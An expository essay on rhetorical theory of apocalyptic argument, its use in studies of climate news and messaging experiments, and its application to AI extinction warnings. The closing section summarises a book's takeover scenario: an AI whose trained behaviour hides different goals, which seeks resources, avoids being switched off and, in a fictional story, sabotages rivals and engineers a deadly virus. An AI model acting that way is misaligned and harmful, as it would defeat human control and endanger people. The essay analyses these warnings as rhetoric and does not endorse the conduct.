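# Apocalyptic rhetoric theory and arguments about AI catastrophe

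## What rhetorical scholars mean by apocalyptic argument

An apocalyptic argument is an argument that present events are leading to a catastrophic end, which the speaker can foresee and the audience must respond to. Christians know the pattern from the Book of Revelation, but it does not require God, and environmentalists and computer scientists have used it too. Scholars of rhetoric, the study of how speech and writing persuade, have a theory of how such arguments affect their audiences, and most of it comes from three Americans. Kenneth Burke, a literary critic, described in the 1930s the kinds of stories people use to come to terms with evil. Barry Brummett, a scholar of communication, argued in the 1980s that apocalyptic speech is a genre that arises on particular occasions and offers particular comforts. Stephen O'Leary, who taught communication at the University of Southern California,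 drew on Burke's work in the 1990s to develop a full account of apocalyptic argument.

The theory applies to artificial intelligence because much of the public argument about AI is about the end of the world. Some researchers and campaigners issue extinction warnings, which are public claims that AI may kill all or nearly all humans. A common reply is that people have always predicted the end of the world and it has not happened. Both the warnings and the reply depend partly on who can foresee such an end and why anyone should believe them, which people argued about long before computers existed.

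Older explanations of doomsday movements traced the belief to an underlying cause, such as class conflict, a delayed reaction to disaster, the shock of modernization or some mass pathology. Reilly (2001), in *The Long View*, recounts that several of these explanations were plausible but none covered all the movements. The movements did share a way of talking, so O'Leary (1994), in *Arguing the Apocalypse*, explained their appeal rhetorically. He asked his readers to consider "that people are actually persuaded by apocalyptic arguments" (quoted in Berger, *Ends and Means*).

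### Burke's frames

Burke's *Attitudes Toward History* (1937) grew out of a plan for five magazine articles. Comas (2006), in *Notes on Kenneth Burke's Attitudes Toward History (1937)*, reprints Burke's letters about the work to his friend Malcolm Cowley, an editor at the *New Republic*. Burke wrote that thinkers build "vast symbolic bridges to get them across the gaps of conflict", and he wanted to see how the bridges stood up. The book starts from the problem of evil. It opens with a quotation from a note in which the philosopher William James, then twenty-seven, observed that a mind faced with some evil "seesaws between the effort to improve it away, and resignation".

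Burke called the bridges frames, meaning the kinds of story through which a speaker presents events. A frame sets out who is to blame and what people can do. Burke took his types from literature, including epic, tragedy, comedy, satire and burlesque. Levasseur, in *Edifying arguments and perspective by incongruity*, explains that Burke used these literary kinds as an analogy: each has its "own peculiar way of building the mental equipment" with which people deal with their times. Three of these frames matter for arguments about catastrophe.

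A disaster can be described in a tragic or a comic frame. In a tragic frame, evil is guilt, the end is fixed, and redemption comes through punishment or sacrifice. If a bank fails and loses a town's savings, a tragic account says that the directors were greedy, that ruin was inevitable, and that the town can regain its pride once the chairman is in prison. In a comic frame, which need not be funny, evil is error, the end is open, and people save themselves by recognizing their mistakes. In a comic account of the same failure, the directors trusted a lending rule because it had served them well for twenty years, and the depositors trusted it too.

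A burlesque frame reduces opponents to absurdity and ignores anything that would excuse them. For example, it might portray a bank chairman as a fool who would lend to anyone, and leave out that regulators had approved the loans. In Burke's account, the writer of burlesque ignores the victim's thoughts and takes his outward behavior to a ridiculous conclusion, turning every "perhaps" into a "positively". William F. Buckley Jr.'s essays against New Deal liberals do much of this, contrasting distorted, clownish opponents with plain good sense.

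Burke preferred comedy. Humane enlightenment, he wrote, can go no further than in picturing people "not as vicious, but as mistaken". Mistaken people can still do serious harm, but a community can correct a mistake and keep the person who made it, whereas it has to get rid of a villain. Burke also counted himself among the mistaken. The comic critic assumes that everyone has blind spots and looks for their own. In *George Meredith and the Comic Spirit in Kenneth Burke's Early Poetry*, Schraufnagel cites a Burke scholar who places the comic attitude midway between euphemism and debunking. Schraufnagel himself thinks that critics have expected too much of it, because Burke took the idea from the novelist George Meredith, who had confined comedy to a narrow social world, and because Burke himself was sometimes inclined to satire.

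A process that Burke called victimage underlies the tragic frame. In victimage, people relieve their guilt by putting it on a victim, whom they then punish or cast out. *The Rhetoric of Religion* sets out the steps in verse as the "Iron Law of History". Every social order has rules, and since nobody keeps all of them, order produces guilt. Guilt makes people want redemption, and redemption requires a victim, who can be oneself. The Perfect Response's *Feeling Put-Upon?* explains in everyday terms that when a decision turns out badly, a person can own up, which Burke called mortification, or pass the guilt to someone else, which is the scapegoat principle.

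Burke believed that every culture purges guilt in this way. According to McGraw Hill's textbook material, the rhetorical scholar Celeste Condit thinks he emphasized what cultures share at the expense of how they differ, and victimage is her main example. Her objection is weaker where speakers and audiences grew up with Christian stories of sin and sacrifice, as most people in the American debate about AI did. It would be much stronger against a Burkean reading of the debate in China.

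Burke feared that humanity would destroy itself, yet he still recommended treating the people responsible as mistaken. On the day of the Nagasaki bombing he wrote to Cowley that people would now go on tinkering "until they have blown up the whole damned world". Hill, in *"The Human Barnyard" and Kenneth Burke's Philosophy of Technology*, traces this fear through his career. Burke held that people feel driven to carry whatever they begin to its most complete form. He called this tendency entelechy, a word he borrowed from Aristotle, and he expected technology on that course to end in nuclear war or total pollution. He applied the same idea to language. Someone who has started a line of argument wants to follow it "to the end of the line", whether or not the world is going there.

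### O'Leary's three topoi

O'Leary first published his theory in an article, *A Dramatistic Theory of Apocalyptic Rhetoric* (1993), and then at length in the book. "Dramatistic" is Burke's term for studying human affairs as if they were plays. O'Leary added three topoi, which are standard themes from which speakers build arguments. The topoi of apocalyptic argument are evil, time and authority.

Theodicy is the theological question of how a good God can permit suffering. The apocalyptic answer is that He permits it only until the end of history, when He will bring justice and whatever people endured will turn out to have had a purpose. In Berger's summary, apocalyptic rhetoric deals with evil "by promising an end to time, and therefore to evil". If an apocalyptic account predicts that things will get worse before the end, bad news no longer counts against the speaker. Premillennialists, Christians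 who believe that Christ will return before the thousand-year reign of the saints, expect disaster and persecution in the last days, so a new war fits their expectations. A secular speaker has no God to defend but must still explain where the harm comes from, who is responsible and what will end it.

The topos of time makes the end seem near. The speaker presents history as a sequence, shows that most of it has already happened, and places the audience just before the last step. O'Leary locates a "date or temporal horizon beyond which human choice is superfluous" at that step. For example, in *The Late Great Planet Earth*, an enormously popular book of the 1970s, Hal Lindsey interprets Jesus's statement that "this generation" would see the prophecies fulfilled. Lindsey took this to mean the people alive at the founding of Israel in 1948, put a biblical generation at about forty years, and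 suggested 1988. As Reilly points out, Lindsey's system was tentative enough to escape outright disproof, and the revival it belonged to was still active thirty years later. A firm date probably stirs an audience more, but the prediction can be clearly disproved when the date passes.

Apocalyptic argument depends on authority because nobody can inspect the future. The audience has to rely on someone's interpretation of the signs, and needs reasons to trust the interpreter. Early Christians had the word of the apostles, and later the texts that bore the apostles' names. O'Leary draws here on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished authority based on tradition, on law, and on charisma, the extraordinary gift that followers see in a leader. Apocalyptic speakers tend to combine sources of authority. They rely on an old text, imply that they have a special gift for interpreting it, and sometimes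 explain their reasoning as well. Success with one topos also strengthens the others. When a sign appears on schedule, the end seems closer and the interpreter wiser. The founding of Israel and the atomic bomb had this effect for evangelical preachers, whose picture of the last days had been much easier to dismiss before.

Scholars still sort speeches by these three topoi. *Apocalyptic argumentation* applies them to Donald Trump and to ISIS jihadists, and finds that Trump's supporters and the jihadists both see themselves as fighting for God against the forces of evil. This shows that very different groups use the topoi, but showing that the topoi persuaded anyone would require evidence about audiences.

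A speaker can handle each topos in either of Burke's frames, tragic or comic. A tragic apocalyptic argument presents the catastrophe as fate, while a comic one presents it as where people are heading unless they notice what they are doing.

| | Tragic frame | Comic frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Evil** | Guilt: wicked people or powers cause the harm | Error: people who misjudge their situation cause the harm |
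| **Time** | Closed: events run toward a fixed end | Open: the end depends partly on what people do |
| **Human agency** | People can repent, choose a side or bear witness, but cannot change the end | People can change course, within limits |
| **Redemption** | Punishment or sacrifice of the guilty | Recognition and correction of the mistake |

The speaker's authority also differs between the two frames. A speaker in the tragic frame claims to know a future that is already fixed, and the audience can only believe or disbelieve. A speaker in the comic frame can still claim to know more than the audience, but doesn't claim to know how events will end. Reilly matches the tragic frame, roughly, with premillennialism and the comic frame with postmillennialism, the belief that the church will gradually improve the world for a thousand years and that Christ will then return. Postmillennialists mostly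 read Revelation as metaphor and were guided by what worked.

People move between the frames, and access to power seems to be one reason. When Ronald Reagan's election brought conservative Christians close to government, those who had preached a doomed society needed a reason to help reform it. In his later books, Lindsey offered the hope that conservatives could keep America out of the Antichrist's hands until the end. The televangelist Pat Robertson went further when he ran for president and stopped predicting doom altogether. Softening a prophecy can lose a speaker believers without gaining anyone else. The press remained as suspicious of Robertson as before, according to Reilly, while his old supporters began to suspect him of backsliding on doomsday.

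O'Leary advised keeping the apocalypse in the comic frame, where people may dread disasters without thinking a final one inevitable. This advice has a difficulty that comes from Burke. Desilet and Appel (2011) write in *Choosing a Rhetoric of the Enemy* that comic framing moderates aggression but also appears to remove the ground for condemning real wrongdoing.

### The Millerites, 1843 and 1844

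O'Leary's fullest example is the movement around William Miller, a respectable farmer in upstate New York who concluded from his Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. Miller's authority rested on arithmetic, since he held no church office and claimed no visions. The Book of Daniel says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took each day as a year, started the count in 457 BC, when the Persian king decreed that Jerusalem be restored, and subtracted 457 from 2,300 to get 1843. Anyone with a Bible could check the calculation. Miller and his colleagues invited criticism and answered their critics in print, which Lindsey never did. Reilly reports that O'Leary thought Miller's logic much sounder than Lindsey's, once one grants the premises.

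The topos of evil explains why Miller's message was most popular among people who had worked for the abolition of slavery and for temperance. Years of rallies had ended neither slavery nor drunkenness. Berger quotes O'Leary's view that these reformers had come to see the evils of American society as systemic, with roots in "the nature of the cosmos" as well as in ignorance and apathy. Reform is comic in Burke's sense because it assumes that people will do better once somebody shows them their error. Miller offered the reformers a tragic account after they had seen the comic one fail.

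The rest of the argument's force came from its timing. Millerites expected the end within a year or two, and they saw spreading the news as one of its signs, because scripture foretold a great preaching in the last days. To them, handing out a pamphlet helped fulfill the prophecy. When 1843 had passed, believers noticed that the calendar has no year zero, which moved the predicted year to 1844. The movement settled on October 22, a date proposed by Miller's followers rather than Miller himself.

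Nothing happened on October 22, and Adventists still call it the Great Disappointment. The core of the movement decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, in preparation for Christ's later return to earth. Many of them founded the Adventist churches, while other Millerites turned to abolitionism. For a long time afterwards, only marginal preachers dared to predict a near date. But the pessimism persisted, and after the Civil War it was one reason evangelicals withdrew from politics. The tragic frame therefore still influenced what people did decades after its best-known prediction had failed.

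Berger admires this history but doubts the theory O'Leary applies to it. O'Leary calls the crisis that produced Millerism a breakdown of the comic frame. Berger answers that the breakdown was political and economic, and that renaming it adds nothing. He also thinks O'Leary overlooks desire. Miller wrote rapturously about the last day ("Behold, the Saviour comes!"), and a theory of argument does little to explain why someone would long for the end of the known world. The complaint about desire seems fair, but Berger's objection to the renaming is less convincing, because many reformers met the same setbacks and kept pursuing reform. Economics and politics alone do not distinguish those reformers from the Millerites, but the story each group accepted about its failures might.

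### Why a forecast of ruin can reassure

Brummett (1984), in *Premillennial Apocalyptic as a Rhetorical Genre*, and again in a 1991 book, treated apocalyptic speech as a genre, a kind of speech that recurs because a kind of situation recurs. The situation is one of great change, in which the old systems of meaning fail and people can no longer make sense of events. The speaker then claims that the disorder is part of a plan, that history was always going to pass through this moment, and that those who understand the plan can find their place in it. This helps explain the appeal of apocalyptic speech. It may predict the destruction of nearly everything and still comfort its audience, because it restores the sense that events have an order. Believers can also take it as confirmation that they were right about the world, and they have little to do beyond repenting and agreeing with the prophet.

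The weak point is the phrase "when old systems of meaning fail". O'Leary criticized a similar idea, the sociologists' claim that apocalyptic movements arise from anomie, the disorientation of people whose norms have stopped working. He argued that if a disaster is by definition something that received beliefs cannot explain, then anomie is everywhere, because every belief system eventually encounters such events. A cause that is always present cannot explain why a movement arose in one decade and not in another. Berger adds that Jewish communities often fitted real catastrophes into the story they already had, without turning to apocalypse, when their institutions and symbols remained intact.

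A weaker version of Brummett's claim survives this. When systems of meaning fail, people may become more receptive to apocalyptic argument, but that failure may not be enough to produce it. To use the claim as a prediction, someone would have to measure people's disorientation separately, before knowing whether the argument had caught on. Otherwise the only evidence of disorientation would be the popularity it is supposed to explain.

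### Form and truth

All this describes how an argument affects an audience, but it does not show whether the catastrophe is coming. An engineer might tell people living below a dam that its builders skimped on concrete, that it will fail this spring, and that she can tell from the cracks. Her warning contains evil, time and authority, and if she adds that it is too late to save the dam, it also has the tragic frame. The dam may still fail, and they would need a second engineer, not a rhetorical critic, to find out whether it will.

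O'Leary wrote in 1997 that if public warnings of disaster share their form with religious prophecy, there is reason to doubt how well the public can judge them. He also saw a risk that people would dismiss real threats because the warnings resemble prophecy. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* puts the same idea to practical use by linking each historical type of millennialism to a typical bias, toward overestimating catastrophic risks, underestimating them, or being fatalistic about them. People who assess the risks of new technology can then look for those biases in themselves.

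A subtler argument treats a forecast's apocalyptic form as evidence against it. On this view, people have predicted catastrophe in every age, so they must find such predictions attractive for reasons unrelated to their truth, and a new one deserves less credence. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) notes that skeptics have used this argument against fears about climate change, citing Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass starvation, and that some people dismiss fears about AI on similar grounds. It says we should probably take the argument seriously to some degree. How seriously depends on what other evidence there is. If the only reason to believe in a coming disaster is that many people believe in it, this attraction weakens that reason considerably. It doesn't weaken direct evidence of danger, such as measurements of cracks in a dam.

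The label "apocalyptic" can be unfair to the ideas it describes. Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, revives two complaints from the 1960s. The political theorist Judith Shklar objected that scholars who call secular movements apocalyptic blur real differences between traditions, and the philosopher Hans Blumenberg objected that the label is used to discredit modern ideas by making them sound like the beliefs of a bizarre cult. Jones also thinks scholars can read too much into ordinary language. When George W. Bush announced the strikes on Afghanistan in 2001, he said that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves. Two scholars heard an echo of the kings who hide among the rocks in Revelation, but Jones thinks Bush meant literal caves. Jones would restrict the study of secular apocalyptic thought to writers who openly refer to religious apocalyptic texts,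 figures or ideas.

That rule would exclude many extinction warnings from the study, since even a book-length warning about AI may never mention Revelation. The rule suits historians, who want to know where an idea came from. A critic using O'Leary's topoi makes a smaller claim, such as that a text sets a horizon beyond which choice is useless, or that it rests on its author's power to read signs. The critic can support this by pointing to the passages, without showing where the text's ideas came from. Blumenberg's complaint is harder to escape, because a reader who sees the word "apocalyptic" next to a living person's name will tend to think less of that person's evidence, whatever the critic intended.

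## Climate news coverage: how the theory became a method

O'Leary worked mainly on preachers and prophetic books, where the frame is easy to recognize because the speaker more or less announces it, which newspaper reporters seldom do. In 2009 Christina Foust and William O'Shannon Murphy, rhetorical scholars at the University of Denver, published a study of American press coverage of global warming. They turned O'Leary's tragic and comic frames into features of wording that a reader can look for in almost any text.

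Foust and Murphy searched a news database for articles published between 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, and 2007 that had "global warming" or "climate change" in the headline or opening paragraphs and "catastrophe" anywhere in the text. They found 105 articles: 55 from the *New York Times*, 32 from the *Washington Post*, ten from *Time* or its sister magazines and eight from *USA Today*. They read these closely and quoted examples of each frame, but did not count how many articles used it.

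The articles told much the same story. Greenhouse gases build up, the planet warms, the ice melts, the seas rise, and floods, famine, disease and war follow. The articles presented scientists as people who can read signs that others miss, such as thinner Arctic ice or butterflies in new places. Rhetorical scholars use the word "telos" for the end-point toward which a story moves. Foust and Murphy wanted to know whether the articles' wording left people any way to affect that end-point.

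### Signs of a fixed end

The verb is the plainest marker of apocalyptic rhetoric. A reporter who writes that the seas "could" flood a city implies that someone might still prevent it, while "will" rules that out and "is" suggests that the flood has started. The British chemist James Lovelock told the *New York Times* that most living things "will have to" retreat to the Arctic, a few islands and some oases. The *Washington Post* put a forecast into the present tense, writing that the Arctic ice "melts" and the ice shelves "collapse" as if the reader were watching.

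Many articles mixed the verbs. Foust and Murphy paid particular attention to what they called the "if-will" construction, which joins a condition to a result presented as certain. One article reported that if temperatures climbed by more than 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit, the Greenland ice sheet would probably begin to melt uncontrollably, and that a rapid meltdown would flood coastal cities and farms. The "if" leaves room for hope that people can act, but the "will" or "would" undercuts that hope. The construction alone does not determine the frame, because readers will find the sentence comic in Burke's sense if they think the world can stay below 3.6 degrees, and tragic if they think it can't.

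Another marker is compressed time. In 2006, the *New York Times* reported, "Polar bears are drowning; an American city is underwater; ice sheets are crumbling". Foust and Murphy accepted that a sense of immediacy can create urgency without discouraging anyone. They objected when a writer implies that the final disaster has already begun, or gives so little sense of scale that readers imagine a century of warming as something like an overnight flood. Their example of the second fault, a 1997 report that the planet would warm faster than at any time in 10,000 years, is weak because the same report dated its forecast to 2100.

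Writers can also compare the present with a disaster whose outcome everyone knows. The press likened global warming to a sudden ice age 15,000 years ago, to a mass extinction 250 million years ago and to the film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Readers could conclude that humanity would go the same way without a reporter saying so. All the markers tend to appear together in discussions of feedback loops, in which warming causes more warming. The columnist Bob Herbert wrote that once the planet was warm enough to start breaking up the West Antarctic ice sheet, stopping the process might be impossible. Although he hedged with "could" and "may", Foust and Murphy still found the implication tragic.

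Readers cannot use these markers to tell fatalism from accurate reporting. One passage that Foust and Murphy present as tragic states that the oceans are rising and mountain glaciers are shrinking. Both claims were true, and a reporter who wrote that the oceans "could be" rising would have misled readers. A verb of certainty is better evidence of a tragic frame when it describes something people might still prevent.

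### Signs of an open end

In the comic articles, people have choices, within limits. The columnist Nicholas Kristof listed cheap first steps, such as mass transit, better insulation and efficient light bulbs, that could cut global emissions by a third. The climate scientist Gerald Meehl told the *Washington Post* that "it does make a difference what we do", although the article began by saying that warming was already on course to cross a dangerous threshold. Another climatologist distinguished a crisis from a catastrophe. A crisis is a moment in a story when the characters can still think their way through, and a catastrophe is only one possible outcome.

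Comic articles also limit the disaster in place and time, though they can still predict enormous suffering. One described a one-meter rise in sea level over 93 years that would flood the deltas of the Nile and of Bangladesh, where millions of people live. It also said climate change might displace a billion people. Foust and Murphy classed the article as comic because the harm falls short of the end of everything and comes slowly enough for people to act.

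Foust and Murphy gave communicators three pieces of advice. The first was to connect the danger with something the audience already cares about. A conservative who doubts the climate science, for example, might still want America to stop depending on foreign oil. The second was to avoid ultimatums like "act in ten years or face an apocalypse", and instead say how long people have and what they can do in that time. The third was for journalists to begin with human activities rather than with a mysterious rise in carbon dioxide. They added that saving energy at home, such as by changing light bulbs, would not be enough unless it led to collective action. They also worried that the comic frame could become an excuse for doing nothing.

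Few people followed the advice about ultimatums. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism*, an essay by a writer who once shared the dread it describes, recalls that in 2007 the head of the UN's climate panel gave the world five years to act, and that in 2018 a UN report was still extending the time. A deadline for action can pass years before the harm is due, so the essay is not quite fair in treating such deadlines as failed prophecies. But they do give doubters something to quote. The essay more shrewdly observes that doubters often blame the troubles of environmental politics on "doomists" and so tell an apocalyptic story of their own with different villains.

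Foust and Murphy's evidence supports less than they concluded from it. They analyzed articles but did not study readers, so they could show that an article presented the future as closed, but not that it made readers give up. By searching for "catastrophe", they also selected the articles most likely to sound apocalyptic. They acknowledged this and suggested that others study everyday reporting. Their main evidence that the tragic frame fails was that the United States did very little about emissions during the decade when the press was using it. Industry lobbying and the cost of cutting emissions could also explain this inaction. Separating these causes would require an experiment or a comparison with a country whose press was less apocalyptic.

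### Experiments on dire messages

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, reported two experiments of the kind that critics of alarming messages most often want, in which a frightening message makes people believe in the threat less. They reasoned that many people need to think the world is just and orderly. A message about innocent people suffering from a warming climate threatens that belief, and denying the warming protects it.

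In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates rated how just they thought the world was and later read an article about global warming. Some read a version that ended with disaster, and others read one that ended with possible solutions. Students who read the disastrous ending became more skeptical, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half of them got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest got sentences that said the opposite. After seeing a dire message, those the researchers had nudged toward believing in justice were more skeptical than the others. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, Willer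 concluded that most people can get past their skepticism if communicators are less apocalyptic and present solutions.

The mechanism is plausible, but the samples are very small. The second experiment had about 22 people in each group, and a difference between groups that small can easily disappear when someone repeats the experiment. The first experiment changed two things at once, because the gentler article was less frightening and also offered a solution.

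Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They asked researchers around the world to propose messages and exercises that might change people's views and behavior on climate change, and chose 11. They then randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking task in which each completed page paid for a real tree.

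The gloomy message increased sharing the most, by 12.1% over the control group (with a 94% probability that the true figure lies between 9.8% and 14.6%). Even people who doubted climate change became more willing to share. Sharing was the only measure on which the gloomy message did best. Making climate change feel closer to home increased belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to a child to be read in the future increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. Among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies. It also reduced tree planting.

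That last result looks like the resignation that Foust and Murphy feared, and Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have come to see planting a tree as futile. They also suggest that participants may have run out of patience before the final task, because the exercises that reduced tree planting took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained and five of the other exercises increased planting. The fall in policy support among doubters is harder to explain by fatigue. It also matters for polarization, because lower support among doubters widens the gap between them and believers even if believers' views don't change.

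This experiment gives only mixed support to the comic side of the theory. The letter to a child, which asks people to describe what they are doing about the problem, raised policy support among nearly everyone, including most doubters. But a friendly appeal to work together made people with very little belief in climate change up to 12% less willing to share information. Other researchers pooled experiments on hopeful climate messages and found that assuring people that society can deal with the problem raised their engagement by only 0.05 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero.

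Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change people's behavior by frightening them, is much older than the climate debate and more favorable to the use of fear. The meta-analysis *Appealing to fear* (2015) covers 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, many of them in studies of health. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.27 standard deviations, which means the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Stronger fear worked better than weaker fear. The appeals also worked better when they asked for something people need to do only once, and when they included a statement of efficacy, which tells people that an action would work and that they can take it. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after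 all* (2015) that there was no evidence of fear appeals backfiring. She also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.27.

So fear does not generally produce resignation. This doesn't refute the theory, because a frightening message is not necessarily a tragic one. "Get vaccinated or you may die" is frightening but comic in Burke's sense, because the listener can prevent the death. A fair test of the tragic frame would keep the threatened harm the same and vary only whether people could still avoid it. None of these experiments did quite that. The findings on efficacy fit Foust and Murphy's view that people need something to do, but they fit less well with the advice to soften the danger.

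*When a bleak future comes closer* (2024), an experiment on climate messages, partly tested the effect of compressed time. Frightening messages set in the near future made people see more of a problem, and feel more involved in it, than hopeful ones did. Foust and Murphy would have expected a near disaster to discourage readers. People who see a problem don't necessarily act on it, but the result makes it doubtful that a short time horizon alone discourages them.

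A meta-analysis from the University of Geneva complicates their advice to emphasize human responsibility. Tobias Brosch and Mario Herberz combined 71 studies with 216,000 participants to compare 15 ways of communicating about climate change. According to Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action*, almost all of them helped, and emotional stories, moral arguments and a sense of wonder at nature were among the strongest. The exception was messages about individual or collective responsibility, such as "success depends largely on you", which had little or no effect. Brosch thinks they may provoke reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be pushing. Telling people that the outcome depends on them is a major part of the comic frame, so communicators may need to show people what they can do without lecturing them about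 who is responsible.

### When division is the right response

Foust and Murphy treated division as a drawback. Steven Schwarze, a scholar of environmental communication at the University of Montana, had argued in 2006 that it is sometimes needed, using the example of Libby, Montana, a town with a long history of asbestos contamination. He wrote that division is fitting where "identification and consensus have obscured recognition of damaging material conditions". If residents think of themselves and the town's largest employer as one family, a story in which everybody made mistakes protects the employer.

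Schwarze called the alternative melodrama. Schwarze, Peeples and colleagues (2014) explain in *Environmental melodrama, coal, and the politics of sustainable energy* that a melodrama presents a conflict between social or political interests, pushes the two sides apart, treats the issue as a moral one, and gives the audience a single strong feeling about it. They apply the idea to *The Last Mountain*, a 2011 documentary about companies that blast the tops off West Virginia mountains to reach the coal. For most of its length, the film has clear victims and a clear villain, Don Blankenship of Massey Energy. Massey paid a fine of $168,000, less than an hour's profit, for 500 safety violations at one mine in 2009. The next year, an explosion there killed 29 miners.

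The film then turns to climate change and renewable energy, and Schwarze and colleagues think it loses its force because it abandons the melodrama. Terence Check, another rhetorical scholar, had concluded the opposite about climate. He argued that melodrama suits a problem with a villain who is "powerful, ubiquitous, deceitful, and identifiable", and he doubted that climate change had a single such villain. Both arguments rest on readings of texts, so neither shows what an audience would do. But an outsider can check one condition of Schwarze's argument, which is whether someone is hiding a harm. If an employer has concealed that its product is killing people, a charitable account of its errors is inaccurate.

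Melodrama also makes it harder to sort texts into tragic and comic. Its villains are guilty, as in the tragic frame, but its end is open because the heroes may win. A critic therefore has to judge how a text treats evil separately from how it treats time. For example, an author can blame a company bitterly and still think there is time to stop it, or regard the end as certain and blame nobody.

### Five predictions

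The theory and the climate research together suggest five predictions about how audiences respond to warnings, which the AI debate can test.

1. Tragic warnings produce resignation. People who accept the warning conclude that nothing they do will matter, and they do less. Evidence that a warning frightened people is not enough to confirm this, since fear often moves people to act.

2. Tragic warnings lead people to dismiss the speaker as an alarmist. Foust and Murphy saw this in the treatment of climate scientists as Chicken Littles. The experiments mostly measured belief in the danger, whereas this prediction is about trust in the person who warns of it.

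3. Tragic warnings divide an audience into believers and unbelievers. Brosch found in a review of research on collective climate action that emotions can draw a group together and also deepen existing divisions between groups. To confirm the prediction, the two sides would have to move further apart after hearing the warning, since they may have disagreed just as much before.

4. Tragic warnings start a search for someone to punish. This comes from Burke's idea of victimage and has little support in the climate study. Foust and Murphy complained of nearly the reverse, that coverage which blamed the warming on "rise in temperatures" let the people responsible escape notice. The prediction should hold best for warnings that name a guilty party, and it sits awkwardly with the first, because someone who has given up has little reason to look for culprits. Both could still come true of different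 people in the same audience.

5. Comic warnings build wider coalitions. People who disagree about politics, or about how likely the catastrophe is, should come to support the same measures. The experiments give reason for caution here, since the appeal to work together put off some of the very people it needed to win over.

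## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": a certain end with a condition attached

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is one of the most widely discussed extinction warnings about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would kill all humans if anyone built it with today's methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, and Nate Soares is its president. The book came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller.

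Yudkowsky had made much the same case in a March 2023 article for TIME. An open letter had just called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He respected the signatories but did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The article is blunter than the book in places, and he made clear what he expected to happen in notes he added over the next two days.

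### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is an "easy call" that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

The book's argument starts from the way companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting an enormous array of numbers until the results are good enough, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they can't yet read in those numbers what the system is aiming at. Training rewards behavior, but the preferences behind it may differ from what the behavior suggests. The book compares this with evolution, which gave humans appetites that led them to eat mostly healthy food in the environment where those appetites evolved but no longer do. An AI might likewise be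 helpful in training and want something quite different once it has more options. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review by the novelist and English professor Konstantinou, quotes the book's forecast that those wants will be "weird and surprising, and will bear little resemblance to anything nice".

Whatever goals a superintelligence had, it could probably achieve more of them with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch it off. That would bring it into conflict with people, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people would lose as surely as a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. Engineers usually learn from disasters, but nobody would survive this one, so they would have to get superintelligence right on the first try. The book concludes that nobody should build it until the science is much better.

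*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a short story in which an AI named Sable gathers money and power, sabotages rival companies and engineers a virus that causes cancer. The book presents only the story's ending as a prediction, and says that even the ending holds only if people let such a story begin. The story is a very clear example of what rhetorical scholars call a telos, because the book fixes the end and leaves the whole middle open.

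### Certain after, open before

No rhetorical scholar appears to have coded the book for Foust and Murphy's markers, such as verbs of certainty and compressed time. The coding in the table below is therefore new, and a second reader might classify some of the sentences differently. The sentences come from the book, the publisher's description on its website, the TIME article and its notes, and *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a web page where the authors recruit people for a demonstration in Washington.

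| Words | Source | Verb | Time horizon | Who acts | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" | Yudkowsky and Soares | "will", after "if" | Once someone builds it | Any company or group | Tragic end, open condition |
| "its creation can yet be prevented" | Yudkowsky and Soares | "can" | Still open | Nobody named | Comic |
| "we know where almost all paths lead" | The book, in Konstantinou | "know", "lead" | None | Nobody | Tragic |
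| "an artificial superintelligence would crush us" | Book's website | "would" | Once a conflict starts | The AI | Tragic |
| "it's not too late to change course" | Book's website | "is" | Now | Nobody named | Comic |
| "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" | TIME | "will", after "if" | No date | "We" | Tragic end, open condition |
| "We are not on course to be prepared in any reasonable time window" | TIME | "are not" | Foreseeable future | "We" | Leans tragic |
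| "Shut it all down" | TIME | Command | Now | Governments | Comic |
| "I expect that we all die" | TIME, added note | "expect", "die" | No date | Nobody | Tragic |
| "We've done it before, and we can do it again" | March page | "can" | Past and future | Humanity | Comic |

The book mostly uses verbs of certainty to describe what happens once a superintelligence exists, and uses "can" and commands when discussing whether anyone builds one. O'Leary wrote of a horizon beyond which human choice is superfluous. In the book, that horizon is an undated event, the building of a superintelligence.

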